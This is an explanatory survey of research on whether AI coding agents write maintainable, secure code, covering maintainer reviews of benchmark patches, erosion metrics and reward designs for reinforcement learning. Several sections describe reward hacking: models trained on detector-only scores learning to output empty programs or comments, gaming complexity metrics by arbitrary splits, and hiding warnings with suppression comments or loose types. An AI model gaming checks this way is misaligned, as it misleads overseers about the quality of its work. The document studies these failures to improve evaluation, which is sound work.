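A programmer reading the `getattr` version of the invoice function might ask why customers without a country get invoices in dollars. In open-source projects, maintainers ask such questions when they decide which patches to merge. They can object to problems that tests and analyzers miss, such as a patch that doesn't fit with how the rest of the repository works. But they decide before anyone has had to extend the code, so another way to judge a patch is to see how well the next change goes.

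### Four maintainers and 296 patches

METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, asked four active maintainers to review 296 patches that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. Two maintain scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The other two maintain Sphinx, which builds documentation, and pytest, a testing tool. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems.

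The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally would, in private copies of the projects. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written a patch. They either accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave a main reason for any rejection. METR removed leftover debugging files from the agents' patches and asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made acceptance easier. It also told them that the patches had passed an automated grader, since the projects' own automatic checks no longer ran on such old code.

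The main comparison uses 265 patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. On average, the share of attempts that maintainers accepted was 34.9 percentage points lower than the share that passed the tests. Adjusting for inconsistent reviewing reduced the gap to 24.2 points.

### The adjustment for inconsistent reviewing

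To measure how inconsistent reviewers are, METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so an acceptance rate of 34% becomes 50%.

Together, the two gaps imply that about 58% of attempts passed the tests and that maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. Maintainers accepted about 40% of the patches that passed, compared with nearly 70% of the human patches. METR concludes that roughly half of the passing patches would not be merged, even after the adjustment.

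Dividing by 0.68 assumes that maintainers would also reject 32% of the agents' patches that deserved merging. The 68% baseline comes from only 47 patches, so sampling error alone puts it between about 55% and 81%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. Across that range, there is still a gap of about 16 to 30 points.

A more lenient standard gives much the same result. The maintainers also estimated how close each patch was to being mergeable, and about 85% of the human patches were at least 80% of the way there. When METR counted every passing patch that met this threshold as a success, the models' scores still fell to about half of their test scores, so the rejections were not just about minor details.

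The blinding was imperfect because, as METR notes, maintainers could have remembered the human patches, which were already part of their projects, or recognised a model's style. Seeing the same problem several times did not make the maintainers harsher or more lenient.

METR may also have underestimated how many good patches the tests reject. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid patch for only one of those problems. But METR did not pick these patches at random, and OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found many overly strict tests. If maintainers would have accepted more of the failing patches, the true gap is smaller.

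### Reasons for rejection and differences between models

Some rejected patches had style problems or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the repository, and some did not solve the reported problem at all, although they had passed its tests. The tests were too loose to catch these failures, but better tests could have caught them.

The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its passing patches functionally wrong. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on many problems that earlier had failed, but with poor code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models, though about as many of its patches passed.

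METR also expressed the results as time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time a person would need to complete tasks at which the model succeeds half the time.

| Model | Passing patches reviewed | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
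| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The benchmark's tasks vary little in length, so these estimates extrapolate beyond the data, and METR trusts only the large difference between the last two columns. GPT-5 would have ranked slightly above Claude Opus 4 if scored by tests, but it ranked below Claude Opus 4 when judged by maintainers.

The evidence that the gap between test scores and maintainer acceptance is growing is weak. The models' test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than their adjusted acceptance rates, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR counted only models that led the benchmark when they came out, the difference dropped to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the gap narrowed over time. All three projects had a gap, ranging from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest.

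METR does not conclude that the models could not write acceptable patches. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The study covers only one benchmark and one agent program, and its newest model dates from late 2025.

### An earlier study, and newer models

In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* reported a smaller comparison with larger tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two open-source projects, which had taken the maintainers an average of 1.3 hours each. Its attempts passed the human author's tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 patches, one per task, and judged none ready to merge.

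Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting, linting or type problems. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch ready, about a third of the time the original work took. These are rough estimates by outsiders. One of the two projects, stdlib-js, supplied 15 of the 18 tasks, and both are unusually demanding about documentation and tests.

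The August study does not isolate the effect of training, but METR suggests that if reinforcement learning relies on scores a program can compute, models may improve most at whatever such programs can check. The later study found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained mainly in quality, which shows that models can also improve on goals that such programs don't check. This may have happened because its developers had other ways to reward quality.

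For models from late 2026, the closest evidence comes from Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, a benchmark of 100 tasks from 12 open-source projects. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 61.8% of the tasks when only correctness counted and 39.3% when its code also had to pass four quality checks. The figures were 60% and 36.8% for GPT-6 Astra, and 46.8% and 18.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model. The share of correct solutions that also passed the quality checks rose from 39% with Opus 4.7 to 64% with Opus 5.5. These checks use language models instead of maintainers, so the figures can't be compared directly with METR's.

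### Merge decisions as a score

A lab could use maintainers' decisions directly as the score, giving an attempt 1 if they would merge it and 0 if not. If maintainers never accepted a bad patch and accepted 68% of good ones, random disagreement at that level would slow training only about as much as the errors in SWE-Bench Pro's tests, according to Rad and colleagues' calculation. But a maintainer may object to a particular style every time, and training would then teach the model that person's taste, which might suit pytest but not the shop.

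Review time is a bigger obstacle. One pass through the *CodeMidas* tasks, with 32 attempts at each, produces about 177,000 patches. At ten minutes per patch, reviewing them would take one person almost 30,000 hours, or about 15 years of full-time work.

Maintainers of public projects have already accepted or rejected many patches, but the records of those decisions are hard to use. In *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026) read the discussions of 654 rejected pull requests, 109 from each of five coding agents and 109 from people. In 67.9% of them, nobody had explained the rejection. Reviewers cited a bug or a broken interface in 1.1% of the agents' rejected requests, and poor design in 0.9%.

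More often, the project had chosen another solution (9.2%) or the request had gone inactive (7.5%). Some requests were experiments their authors never meant to merge. The agent Devin automatically closes its own inactive requests, and inactivity accounted for 32.1% of its rejections. Scoring every unmerged request as zero would often penalise code that had nothing wrong with it.

Acceptance rates can also mislead. In the larger dataset from which Nakashima and colleagues drew their sample, projects accepted 85.8% of pull requests made with OpenAI's Codex, 82.6% of those from people and 55.0% of those made with GitHub's Copilot. But users choose which of an agent's patches to submit and can correct them first, and different agents may get different kinds of work. The rates therefore reflect the users and projects as well as the agents.

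### When agents extend their own code

A maintainer who rejects tangled code expects it to be hard to change. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and elsewhere, with support from Snorkel AI, built SlopCodeBench to observe that difficulty. It has 36 problems, each with three to eight stages called checkpoints. The agent starts with an empty folder, writes a program to a specification, and then extends its own program as new specifications arrive. At each checkpoint it sees only the current specification and the code, not its earlier conversation.

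In one problem, the agent writes a tool that searches Python files for text patterns. The next specification adds JavaScript and C++, a later one requires searches by grammatical structure, and the last adds three more languages. An agent that starts by writing Python-specific code throughout the tool has to rework it repeatedly. The specifications describe only the program's inputs and outputs, so the agent can choose a better design.

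The researchers measure two kinds of decline. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match a list of wasteful patterns. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. It starts from cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function and is roughly the number of decisions plus one. Each function gets a weight:

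weight = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the combined weight of all functions with a complexity above 10, divided by the combined weight of all functions.

Suppose the shop's invoicing program has one large function with 64 lines and a complexity of 12, which gives it a weight of 12 × √64 = 96. It also has eight small functions with 16 lines and a complexity of 3, each weighing 12, for another 96. The large function holds 96 of the total weight of 192, so erosion is 0.5. A new tax rule needs 36 lines and five decisions. If an agent adds them to the large function, its complexity rises to 17 and its weight to 170, which raises erosion to 0.64. If the agent writes a separate function instead, erosion falls to 0.42. The shop's tests would give both versions the same result.

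Across 15 models, erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs through a problem, and verbosity rose in 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions per program grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 to 240 lines. The final version contained seven nearly identical blocks for seven command-line options, because the agent never wrote a shared helper.

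The researchers ran the same measures on 473 human-written Python repositories. Erosion averaged 0.34 in these repositories, compared with 0.68 in the agents' programs. It rose over time in 53% of the repositories, and per step it rose about five times faster in the agents' code. The difference in speed is less certain than the difference in level, because each agent step adds a whole new feature to a young program, while the human steps come from a sample of up to 30 saved changes, mostly in mature projects.

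It is also unclear how much harm the erosion did. The average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled between the start and end of a problem, and the pass rate on the core tests fell from 64.6% to 35.5%. But later checkpoints may be harder, and agents have to read more code. Separating these causes from the erosion would require a run in which the same agent continues from cleaner code.

Agents can write tidier code when asked. With a prompt that listed habits to avoid, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, well below the human average. But it solved 9.2% of checkpoints instead of 14.8%, and cost 11% more per checkpoint. GPT-5.3 Codex's erosion fell from 0.64 to 0.42, and it solved as many checkpoints as before. In most cases the code still got worse from one checkpoint to the next.

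Erosion is quick to compute, so a lab could subtract it from the score. But an agent could then eliminate the erosion from a function of complexity 19 by splitting it into two arbitrary halves of complexity 10, even if the halves were harder to follow than the whole. Verbosity depends on the chosen list of patterns. The paper describes 137 rules, while Snorkel AI's leaderboard page, *SlopCode Bench*, lists 205 different ones. GPT-5.5's verbosity is 0.32 in the paper and 0.27 on the leaderboard.

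*Beyond Isolated Tasks* reports a similar pattern when agents handled 963 pull requests in order in existing repositories. Testing each request separately overstated the agents' abilities by up to 20 percentage points, because it hid the effects of their earlier mistakes. Their code also became more complex than the human developers' code, even when it passed the tests.

### The same task on agent code and human code

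Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, compared how well agents build on agent-written and human-written code, which SlopCodeBench does not do. Their method, CodeThread, turns an ordinary benchmark problem into two tasks. In the first, the researchers empty the functions that the problem concerns, leaving only their names and arguments, and an agent writes them again. They keep the result only if it passes the existing tests but does not yet solve the original problem. In the second, the same agent tries to solve that problem twice, once starting from the code with the agent's functions and once from the code with the human ones.

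The experiment covered four models and 1,377 problems from four benchmarks. The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points, when the agent built on agent code instead of human code.

| Benchmark | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
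| FeatBench | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

Success fell in 12 of the 16 comparisons. The FeatBench row covers only 16 problems, so GPT-5's drop of 12.5 points is a difference of two problems. Each model attempted each problem only once per condition, so some of the differences are luck. The two attempts had different outcomes in 454 pairs, and the human code did better in 64.3% of them. If the origin of the code made no difference, that share would be about half.

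Patel and colleagues then looked for features that predicted when only the attempt on human code would succeed. Differences in cyclomatic complexity, nesting, vocabulary and length between the agent's functions and the human ones predicted almost nothing. But when the functions differed in how they checked their input or handled errors, the odds that only the attempt on human code succeeded were 1.83 times as high, which would raise a 60% chance to 73%. In some cases the agent had written `getattr` with a default of `None` where the human code would have raised an error. Code that hides an error this way can pass the tests for one task and cause a failure in the next.

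The explanation is far from complete, because all the features together accounted for little of the variation, and a judge model traced the failing test back to the changed behaviour in only about a fifth of the failures it examined. The comparison also favours human code for reasons that have little to do with maintenance, since the final tests come from a pull request whose author was working with the human functions. If those tests rely on a particular type of error that no earlier test required, agent code can fail them however easy it is to modify.

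This suggests that anyone writing a score function should add tests of behaviour before adding measures of style. A complexity penalty would have missed the most important differences here, while a fault-injection test of the emptied functions could have caught some of them immediately.

### Tests of structure

A grader can check whether code is designed to make later changes easy, instead of waiting for one to go wrong. *Needle in the Repo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 21 small C++ repositories written for this purpose. Each has hidden functional tests and a hidden check of one aspect of its structure, such as whether new code reuses what the repository already provides.

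In one task, the agent extends an addition function to more and more types of number. More than half of the 23 configurations tested, each a model with or without an agent program around it, copied the function for every type. The copies all gave correct sums but failed the structural check, which required one general definition that works for new types without new code.

Of the 483 outcomes, 36.2% passed both kinds of test, and 13.3% passed the functional tests but failed the structural check. So about 27% of the solutions that a pass/fail score would have rewarded had the flaw the task was designed to expose. Zhu and colleagues chose tasks that tempt agents into shortcuts, so everyday code may have fewer such flaws. The configurations did much better on single changes (53.5%) than on tasks with several steps (20.6%).

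These checks take little computing time, and a task builder could make passing them a condition for earning any score. But somebody has to write one for each task, and many of them only search for text. In one task, the agent adds a short form of search filter to a repository that already has code for reading filters. The check looks for certain number-conversion functions, such as `std::stoi`, as a sign that the agent wrote a duplicate. An agent could write the same duplicate with a different function, and that search would miss it. Zhu and colleagues tried each check on good solutions, shortcuts and near misses, but training would produce many more variants than they could try.

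Five of the 21 tasks were not solved by any configuration. They may be hard, or their checks may accept too few good designs. Either way, they would be useless for training until some attempts succeeded.

### Whether agents need readable code

In its August study, METR thought it somewhat unlikely that human readability no longer matters if agents will maintain the code, because good structure should help any programmer once a project grows. It raised the possibility because models remember more than people do, type faster and cost less.

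In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) compared an agent's work on six pairs of repositories. The two versions in each pair did the same thing, but one had far more SonarQube warnings. The researchers created the pairs by having agents either clean up a messy repository or make a clean one messy by copying logic and merging helper functions into their callers. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, then attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version. Both researchers work for SonarSource, which makes SonarQube, so their employer's product defines what counts as clean.

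On average, the agent's solutions passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on the clean versions and 92.1% on the messy ones. This result supports the objection and goes against the company's commercial interest. But on clean code, the agent used 7.1% fewer input tokens and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited.

The evidence that cleaning saves tokens is weaker than the evidence that it reduces rereading. Excluding six control tasks, the agent read fewer tokens on the clean version in 16 of 27 tasks and more in the other 11. If each task were equally likely to go either way, the clean version would come out ahead in at least 16 about 22% of the time. Rereading fell in all six pairs. Token use also varied with the kind of cleaning. In one repository, cleaning replaced two functions of several hundred lines with short ones that call named helpers, and a task there took 35% fewer input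 tokens. In another, cleaning added helpers but left the central logic unchanged, and a task took 8% more.

Trivedi and Schmitt also removed suppression comments and similar markers from both versions. In the two pairs where little else changed, this made almost no difference to the number of tokens. Comments such as `# noqa` may hide faults from a linter, but they do not appear to slow down the next agent.

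These results fit with those of Patel and colleagues, who found that the usual complexity measures did not predict an agent's later failures. A capable agent seems to cope with untidy code on a single task as long as the code behaves as expected. But the tasks were short, and more than nine in ten tests passed, so clean code could do little to improve the results. Nobody has run the experiment over a year of changes. People also still review most of this code and are responsible for it, and METR's maintainers rejected patches partly because of poor code quality.

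### The cost of measuring later work

CodeThread could be part of a score. After each attempt, the grader would give an agent a follow-up task on the resulting code and add the agent's success to the score. This would reward whatever helps with the next change, without anyone having to define good code in advance.

Adding one follow-up run per attempt roughly doubles the computing for each task, and a single run is weak evidence of a patch's quality. If agents complete the follow-up 50% of the time on one patch and 45% on another, a gap typical of the table above, a grader would need about 800 runs on each patch to make that gap twice its standard error. Token use is a somewhat clearer signal. In Trivedi and Schmitt's trials, the most expensive of ten identical runs typically cost 2.5 times as much as the cheapest. With that much variation, detecting a 7% saving would take roughly 140 runs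 per version.

Training averages over many attempts, so it doesn't need each comparison to be conclusive. But by the selection rule, a habit that lowers follow-up success by five percentage points becomes less common only a tenth as fast as one that lowers it by 50. If the first habit also raises an attempt's chance of passing its immediate tests by six points, and the two results count equally, the habit becomes more common.

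## Static analysis as part of the score

Running an analyzer takes far less computation than running a follow-up task, and several research groups have included analyzer results in the training score. However, a model may learn to avoid warnings without writing better code, for example by adding suppression comments. The complexity measures that analyzers compute also barely predicted where later agents would fail.

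### Tests and detectors in one score

*Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method called REAL, which scores each program with tests and with detectors that analyze the code without running it. The security detectors check for 18 types of weakness. For maintainability, REAL uses Mypy, which reports missing type annotations and values of the wrong type.

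The security detectors trace where data goes. Suppose the shop's website lets visitors look up their orders by email address, and a model writes one of these lines:

```python
connection.query("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = '" + email + "'")
connection.query("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = ?", email)
```

The first line pastes the visitor's text into the database query. A visitor who types `' OR '1'='1` makes the condition true for every row and sees every customer's orders. This attack is called SQL injection. The second line is a parameterized query, in which the database treats whatever the visitor typed as plain text. REAL's detector follows each value through the program and reports any unprotected path from user input to a database call. Yao and colleagues wanted it to miss as few of these paths as possible, even if that meant some false alarms.

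REAL's score is the average of a quality part and a test part. The quality part is 1 if the detectors find nothing and 0 otherwise. The test part is the fraction of tests the program passes. A program that doesn't run gets −1.

Yao and colleagues trained Qwen models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on three sets of Python tasks. SafeSQL consists of database queries, SecCodePLT+ covers 17 types of weakness, and APPS+ contains programming puzzles that they checked with Mypy. They also trained versions on only one part of the score. The table gives the results for the largest model on new tasks. Each cell gives the percentages of programs that worked, were clean (the detectors found nothing), and met both conditions.

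| Score used in training | SafeSQL | SecCodePLT+ | APPS+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 65 / 88 / 59 | 30 / 39 / 11 | 59 / 16 / 11 |
| Tests only | 87 / 6 / 4 | 78 / 35 / 29 | 67 / 15 / 12 |
| Detectors only | 64 / 100 / 64 | 34 / 84 / 29 | 56 / 94 / 54 |
| Both (REAL) | 86 / 100 / 86 | 76 / 83 / 62 | 67 / 92 / 62 |

When the score included both tests and static analysis, programs worked almost as often as after training on tests alone, and far more of them were clean. Training the model to imitate safe reference solutions was less effective on SecCodePLT+, where 46% of its programs both worked and were clean. With the smallest model, however, imitation did slightly better than REAL, at 46% against 40%.

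These figures come from the same detectors that supplied the training reward. A result of 100% on SafeSQL therefore shows that the model learned to satisfy this detector, but another scanner or an attacker might still find vulnerabilities. Some of the improvement is clearly real. In one example, the smallest model first pasted user input into the query, then switched to parameterized queries, which do protect against SQL injection, and finally also corrected the query's logic. The Mypy result is harder to interpret because a loose type such as `Any` can remove a warning as easily as a correct annotation can.

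Yao and colleagues also tried replacing the detectors with security tests that run the program. With these tests, 47% of the largest model's programs on SecCodePLT+ were clean, compared with 83% with REAL. This comparison favours REAL because its own detectors determine which programs are clean. But REAL's programs also worked more often (76% against 63%), and the detectors don't affect that figure.

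### Training on tests alone made one flaw common

In the table's most striking result, training on tests alone produced more working database programs but far fewer clean ones. Before training, 55 of the largest model's 85 SafeSQL programs worked, and 50 of those were clean. After training, 74 worked, but only 3 of those were clean. The two smaller models changed in the same way, with clean programs falling from 39 to 7 and from 46 to 4.

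Unlike the studies of hidden errors and hardcoded keys, this one fully compares a model before and after training on tests, and it shows that such training can make a security flaw much more common. Training tends to favour whichever style is already common, which hardly explains the increase, because 88% of the largest model's programs were clean before training. By the selection rule, programs that pasted user input into the query probably passed more often, though Yao and colleagues do not report the pass rates of the two styles. One possible reason is that a parameterized query can fail in more ways, for instance when the number of values doesn't match the number of question marks.

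The effect was also specific to these tasks. Training on tests alone lowered the largest model's share of clean programs only from 39% to 35% on SecCodePLT+, and from 16% to 15% on APPS+. For most of these flaws, training on tests seems to have made little difference in that model, as the rule predicts for defects that don't affect whether a program passes. Some of the flagged queries may also be harmless, since the detector errs toward false alarms rather than misses.

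### Sums, gates and the empty program

Yao and colleagues included tests in the score because of an early experiment on a different set of security tasks. They rewarded a model only for satisfying the detectors, and it learned to produce empty code or comments, since detectors find no faults in an empty file.

The collapse was not always complete. The largest model still solved most SafeSQL tasks after training on detectors alone, probably because it could earn full marks with programs that still worked. The smallest model did much worse on APPS+, where 99.8% of its programs were clean after the same training but only 4% worked, down from 20%.

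Adding tests to the score doesn't necessarily remove the incentive to submit an empty program. Suppose the score is the average of a test result, which is 0 or 1, and a quality rating between 0 and 1. An empty program fails the tests but has perfect quality, so it scores 0.5. An honest attempt at a hard task, with a 10% chance of passing and a quality of 0.5, scores only 0.3 on average. An alternative is to give a failing program 0 and a passing one 0.5 plus half its quality.

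| | Empty program | Honest attempt, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Average of tests and quality | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.30 |
| Passing the tests as a gate | 0 | 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.075 |

With the average, the empty program scores higher. More generally, if *p* is the chance of passing and *q* the quality, a real attempt outscores the empty program only if *p* + *q* is more than 1. On APPS+, the original 7-billion-parameter model's code passed all the tests 59% of the time and was clean 16% of the time, which adds up to 0.75. Credit for partly correct programs would raise this somewhat, but an empty program might still have outscored the model's typical attempt.

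REAL nevertheless produced working code. A working, clean program scores 1, twice the score of an empty one, and about one in nine of the original model's APPS+ programs already worked and were clean. Training could reinforce those programs from the start, but it could not reinforce an empty program until the model wrote one. The danger of learning to write empty programs is greatest on hard tasks, where a weak model almost never writes a working, clean one.

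A penalty for crashing makes the empty program more attractive, because it never crashes. Suppose 30% of the honest attempts crash and score −1, 10% pass, and 60% run but fail. If the programs that run still have a quality of 0.5, the average score for honest attempts drops from 0.30 to −0.075.

The gate removes this exploit but makes rewards rare. If each attempt has a 10% chance of passing, then in 43% of groups of eight no attempt passes, and GRPO gets no training signal. In another 38%, exactly one passes. That attempt gets an advantage of +2.65 whatever its quality, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the size of its score. Quality therefore affects training only when at least two attempts pass, which happens in 19% of groups. With 32 attempts per task, that share rises to 84%.

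Masud and colleagues recommend against weighted sums that let a good rating on another signal make up for failing the tests. They suggest using tests to gate or filter the other signals, and reporting how much the results depend on the weights. Among the systems they surveyed, fixed weighted sums are common and explicit gates are rare.

### How other designs treat trivial programs

Robeyns and Aitchison gave half of the score to quality, 0.3 to tests and 0.2 to putting the answer in a single, properly formatted code block. Their library of analyzers weights each finding by severity, from 0.5 for a minor remark to 10 for a critical fault. If *W* is the total weight, then

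quality = 1 ÷ (1 + *W*).

The first finding lowers the score the most. One low-severity finding has a weight of 1 and halves the quality of an otherwise perfect program, which lowers its score by 0.25. In a program that already has nine such findings, a tenth lowers the score by less than 0.005. If the analyzers rated an API key pasted into the code as low severity, training would discourage it in clean code but hardly at all in messy code.

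Under this formula, an empty code block with no findings would score 0.70, while a program that passes every test but has one medium-severity finding (weight 2.5) would score only 0.64. Training still did not collapse. With the quality reward, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model passed 69% of tests on new problems, compared with 57% for a copy trained without it. The Llama model's result hardly changed. The pass rate of the weakest model, the 1-billion-parameter OLMo, dropped from 31% to 22% while its quality rating rose, which could be a mild form of the same problem.

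Robeyns and Aitchison also showed expert annotators pairs of solutions from the two Qwen copies, without saying which copy had written which. The annotators preferred the one trained for quality in 78.6% of 159 comparisons. In one published pair, its solution included type annotations, while the other copy's had an unused import and a handler for an error that could never occur. The annotators' judgement was independent of the analyzers used in training, but they saw short snippets and did not have to modify them, so the result is only weak evidence about later maintenance.

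*SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) gives partial credit to code that fails its tests, in an attempt to make rewards less rare. The functional rating is 0.2 for valid Python, 0.4 if the program runs and 0.6 if it prints anything, and passing tests earns the rest. The score is 0.6 times this rating plus 0.4 times a security rating from the scanner Bandit. A program that only prints a zero could therefore score 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.76 with a perfect security rating, while one that passes every test but gets the worst security rating would score 0.60.

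In Sijwali and Saha's pilot with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the security scanner Bandit found no problems in any of the 20 programs from the best version. Only one of those programs (5%) passed any test, and eight were not valid Python. Bandit also found no problems in the programs from the version before reinforcement learning, so the model had nothing to learn from the scanner in this trial. The mean score of 0.41 came almost entirely from the security rating. Sijwali and Saha present the pilot as a check that their system runs and warn against drawing strong conclusions from 20 prompts.

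Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, designed a score that explicitly penalises empty code. Their method, SecCoderX, replaces the scanner with a language model trained to recognise security weaknesses, because scanners are slow, cover a limited set of weaknesses and often need a complete program. It uses no unit tests, which would be expensive to write for 24,000 prompts. Instead, it compares each attempt with the original model's answer to the same prompt:

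- correct formatting earns 1 point, and code judged secure earns 2;
- the length part is 1 if the number of lines is between 30% below and 50% above the original, −0.5 if it is somewhat shorter, and −2 otherwise;
- an interaction term multiplies the security points by the length part and by one plus the similarity of the two programs' structure.

An empty program that the model judges secure scores 1 + 2 − 2 − 4 = −3. An insecure program of normal length scores 2. A program judged secure with 80% structural similarity to the original scores 7.6, even if it returns the wrong exchange rate. The scoring also relies on the original answer working, which nobody has checked.

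The table compares how these designs would score a trivial program and a working program with a flaw, assuming the analyzer or judge finds no fault in the trivial one.

| Design | Trivial program | Working program with a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| REAL | 0.50 (empty) | 0.50 (any finding) |
| Robeyns and Aitchison | 0.70 (empty code block) | 0.64 (one medium-severity finding) |
| SecureCodeRL | 0.76 (prints a zero) | 0.60 (worst security rating) |
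| SecCoderX | −3 (empty) | 2 (insecure, normal length) |
| Passing tests as a gate | 0 (empty) | 0.50 (quality of 0) |

SecCoderX's benefits depend on the benchmark. Wu and colleagues used a measure that counts secure programs in proportion to how well they work. On CyberSecEval, where a rule-based detector checks security and a judge model rates how well the programs work, this measure rose by 3 to 5 points for all three models they trained. On CWEval, which checks both by running the programs, it rose by 3.9 points for one Qwen model and 1.4 for another, and fell by 0.9 for CodeLlama. The changes of 1.4 and 0.9 points each amount to one or two of CWEval's 119 tasks.

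*Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards* (Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues, 2026) uses the fault locations reported by the linter Ruff to assign each penalty to the tokens responsible. If a program works but has an unused import, training can discourage the import without also discouraging the code that made the tests pass.

This could help with faults that have a clear location, such as a hardcoded key, but it is less useful for a missing check, because there is no token to penalise. The linter also has a weight of only 0.1, compared with 0.7 for tests, which limits what a model can gain from a clean report. A 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 46% to 65% on a set of basic Python problems. But Aghadavoodi Jolfaei and colleagues don't report the number of Ruff warnings before and after training, or the results of a run without the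 linter, so the improvement could have come entirely from the tests.

### Fewer warnings or better code

*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies, published up to October 2026, of ways to improve the quality of generated code. Only 70 measured any aspect of quality other than the one they set out to improve. Of the 124 studies of training methods, 15 did. A method meant to make code more secure may therefore make it harder to read without the method's developers noticing.

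Kadam's review also includes evidence that a clean report can be misleading. In one study, human reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that had passed the security analyzer CodeQL. In another, nearly empty output got a perfect score on a standard maintainability index. Analyzers also give different results for the same code. One comparison of generated programs found that Bandit flagged 28–46% of them and CodeQL flagged 9–17%.

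Kadam then trained two versions of Google's Gemma 4 model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and evaluated the results using both the analyzers' own counts and independent measures. An attempt earned a reward only if it passed the tests and the analyzers reported no problems.

The original and trained models were compared using best-of-n, which generates several attempts at a task and keeps the highest-ranked one. Each model made four attempts per task. Attempts that failed the task's example tests were discarded, and the remaining attempt with the lowest weighted count of analyzer warnings was kept. Selection was the same for both models, so the difference between their results shows what training added.

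| Measure | 31B, original | 31B, trained | 26B, original | 26B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability warnings per 1,000 lines | 19.2 | 12.9 | 20.7 | 14.0 |
| Programs with a security warning | 35.6% | 27.7% | 38.3% | 28.9% |
| Complexity per function | 8.9 | 8.4 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| Judge model's rating, 1 to 5 | 4.48 | 4.51 | 4.27 | 4.44 |
| Working and secure on CWEval | 55.4% | 56.2% | 50.4% | 53.2% |
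| Working and secure on BaxBench | 40.1% | 38.2% | 37.1% | 38.5% |

Training reduced maintainability warnings by about a third and security warnings by about a quarter. But SonarQube, which counted the warnings, imports reports from the same analyzers that set the reward. The last four rows do not use those analyzers, and only one of their eight comparisons, the judge's rating of the smaller model, improved by more than the margin of error. Human raters also saw no clear difference.

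The experiment could have missed a useful security gain. The margin of error was about 4 percentage points on BaxBench and 7 to 8 on CWEval, where the experiment could easily have missed a five-point improvement. But the reductions in warnings were well outside their margins of error, and there was no improvement of similar size on the independent measures.

The effect on correctness is unclear. Compared with best-of-n on the original models, the trained 31B model scored 5.7 points lower on HumanEval+ and the trained 26B model scored 6.5 points higher. HumanEval+ is an old set of problems that both models had probably seen in training. On programming contests held after both models' training data ended, the differences were less than 1.5 points.

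These findings seem to conflict with the annotators' strong preference in Robeyns and Aitchison's study, but the two studies used different baselines. Robeyns and Aitchison's did not use the analyzers, whereas Kadam's already used them to choose among four attempts. That selection alone raised the judge's rating of the 31B model from 3.74 for a single attempt to 4.48. Analyzer warnings therefore seem useful for judging quality, and most of the benefit was available without training on them. Robeyns and Aitchison also trained much smaller models, which may have had more to learn.

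Best-of-n needs several attempts for every task a user submits, while training changes the code a model writes on every attempt. Ranking by warnings can also select an incorrect program. As Kadam drew more attempts from the Gemma models, warnings kept falling, but so did the share of HumanEval+ solutions that passed the hidden tests.

A broader comparison on the 31B model gave similar results. Kadam tried 66 published techniques, 29 of them aimed at security. By average scores, 23 of those 29 produced fewer warnings from a rule-based detector than best-of-n did, but only six of them produced more programs that both worked and were secure on CWEval. Only one of the 66 beat best-of-n on its main target by more than the margin of error, about as many as chance would produce.

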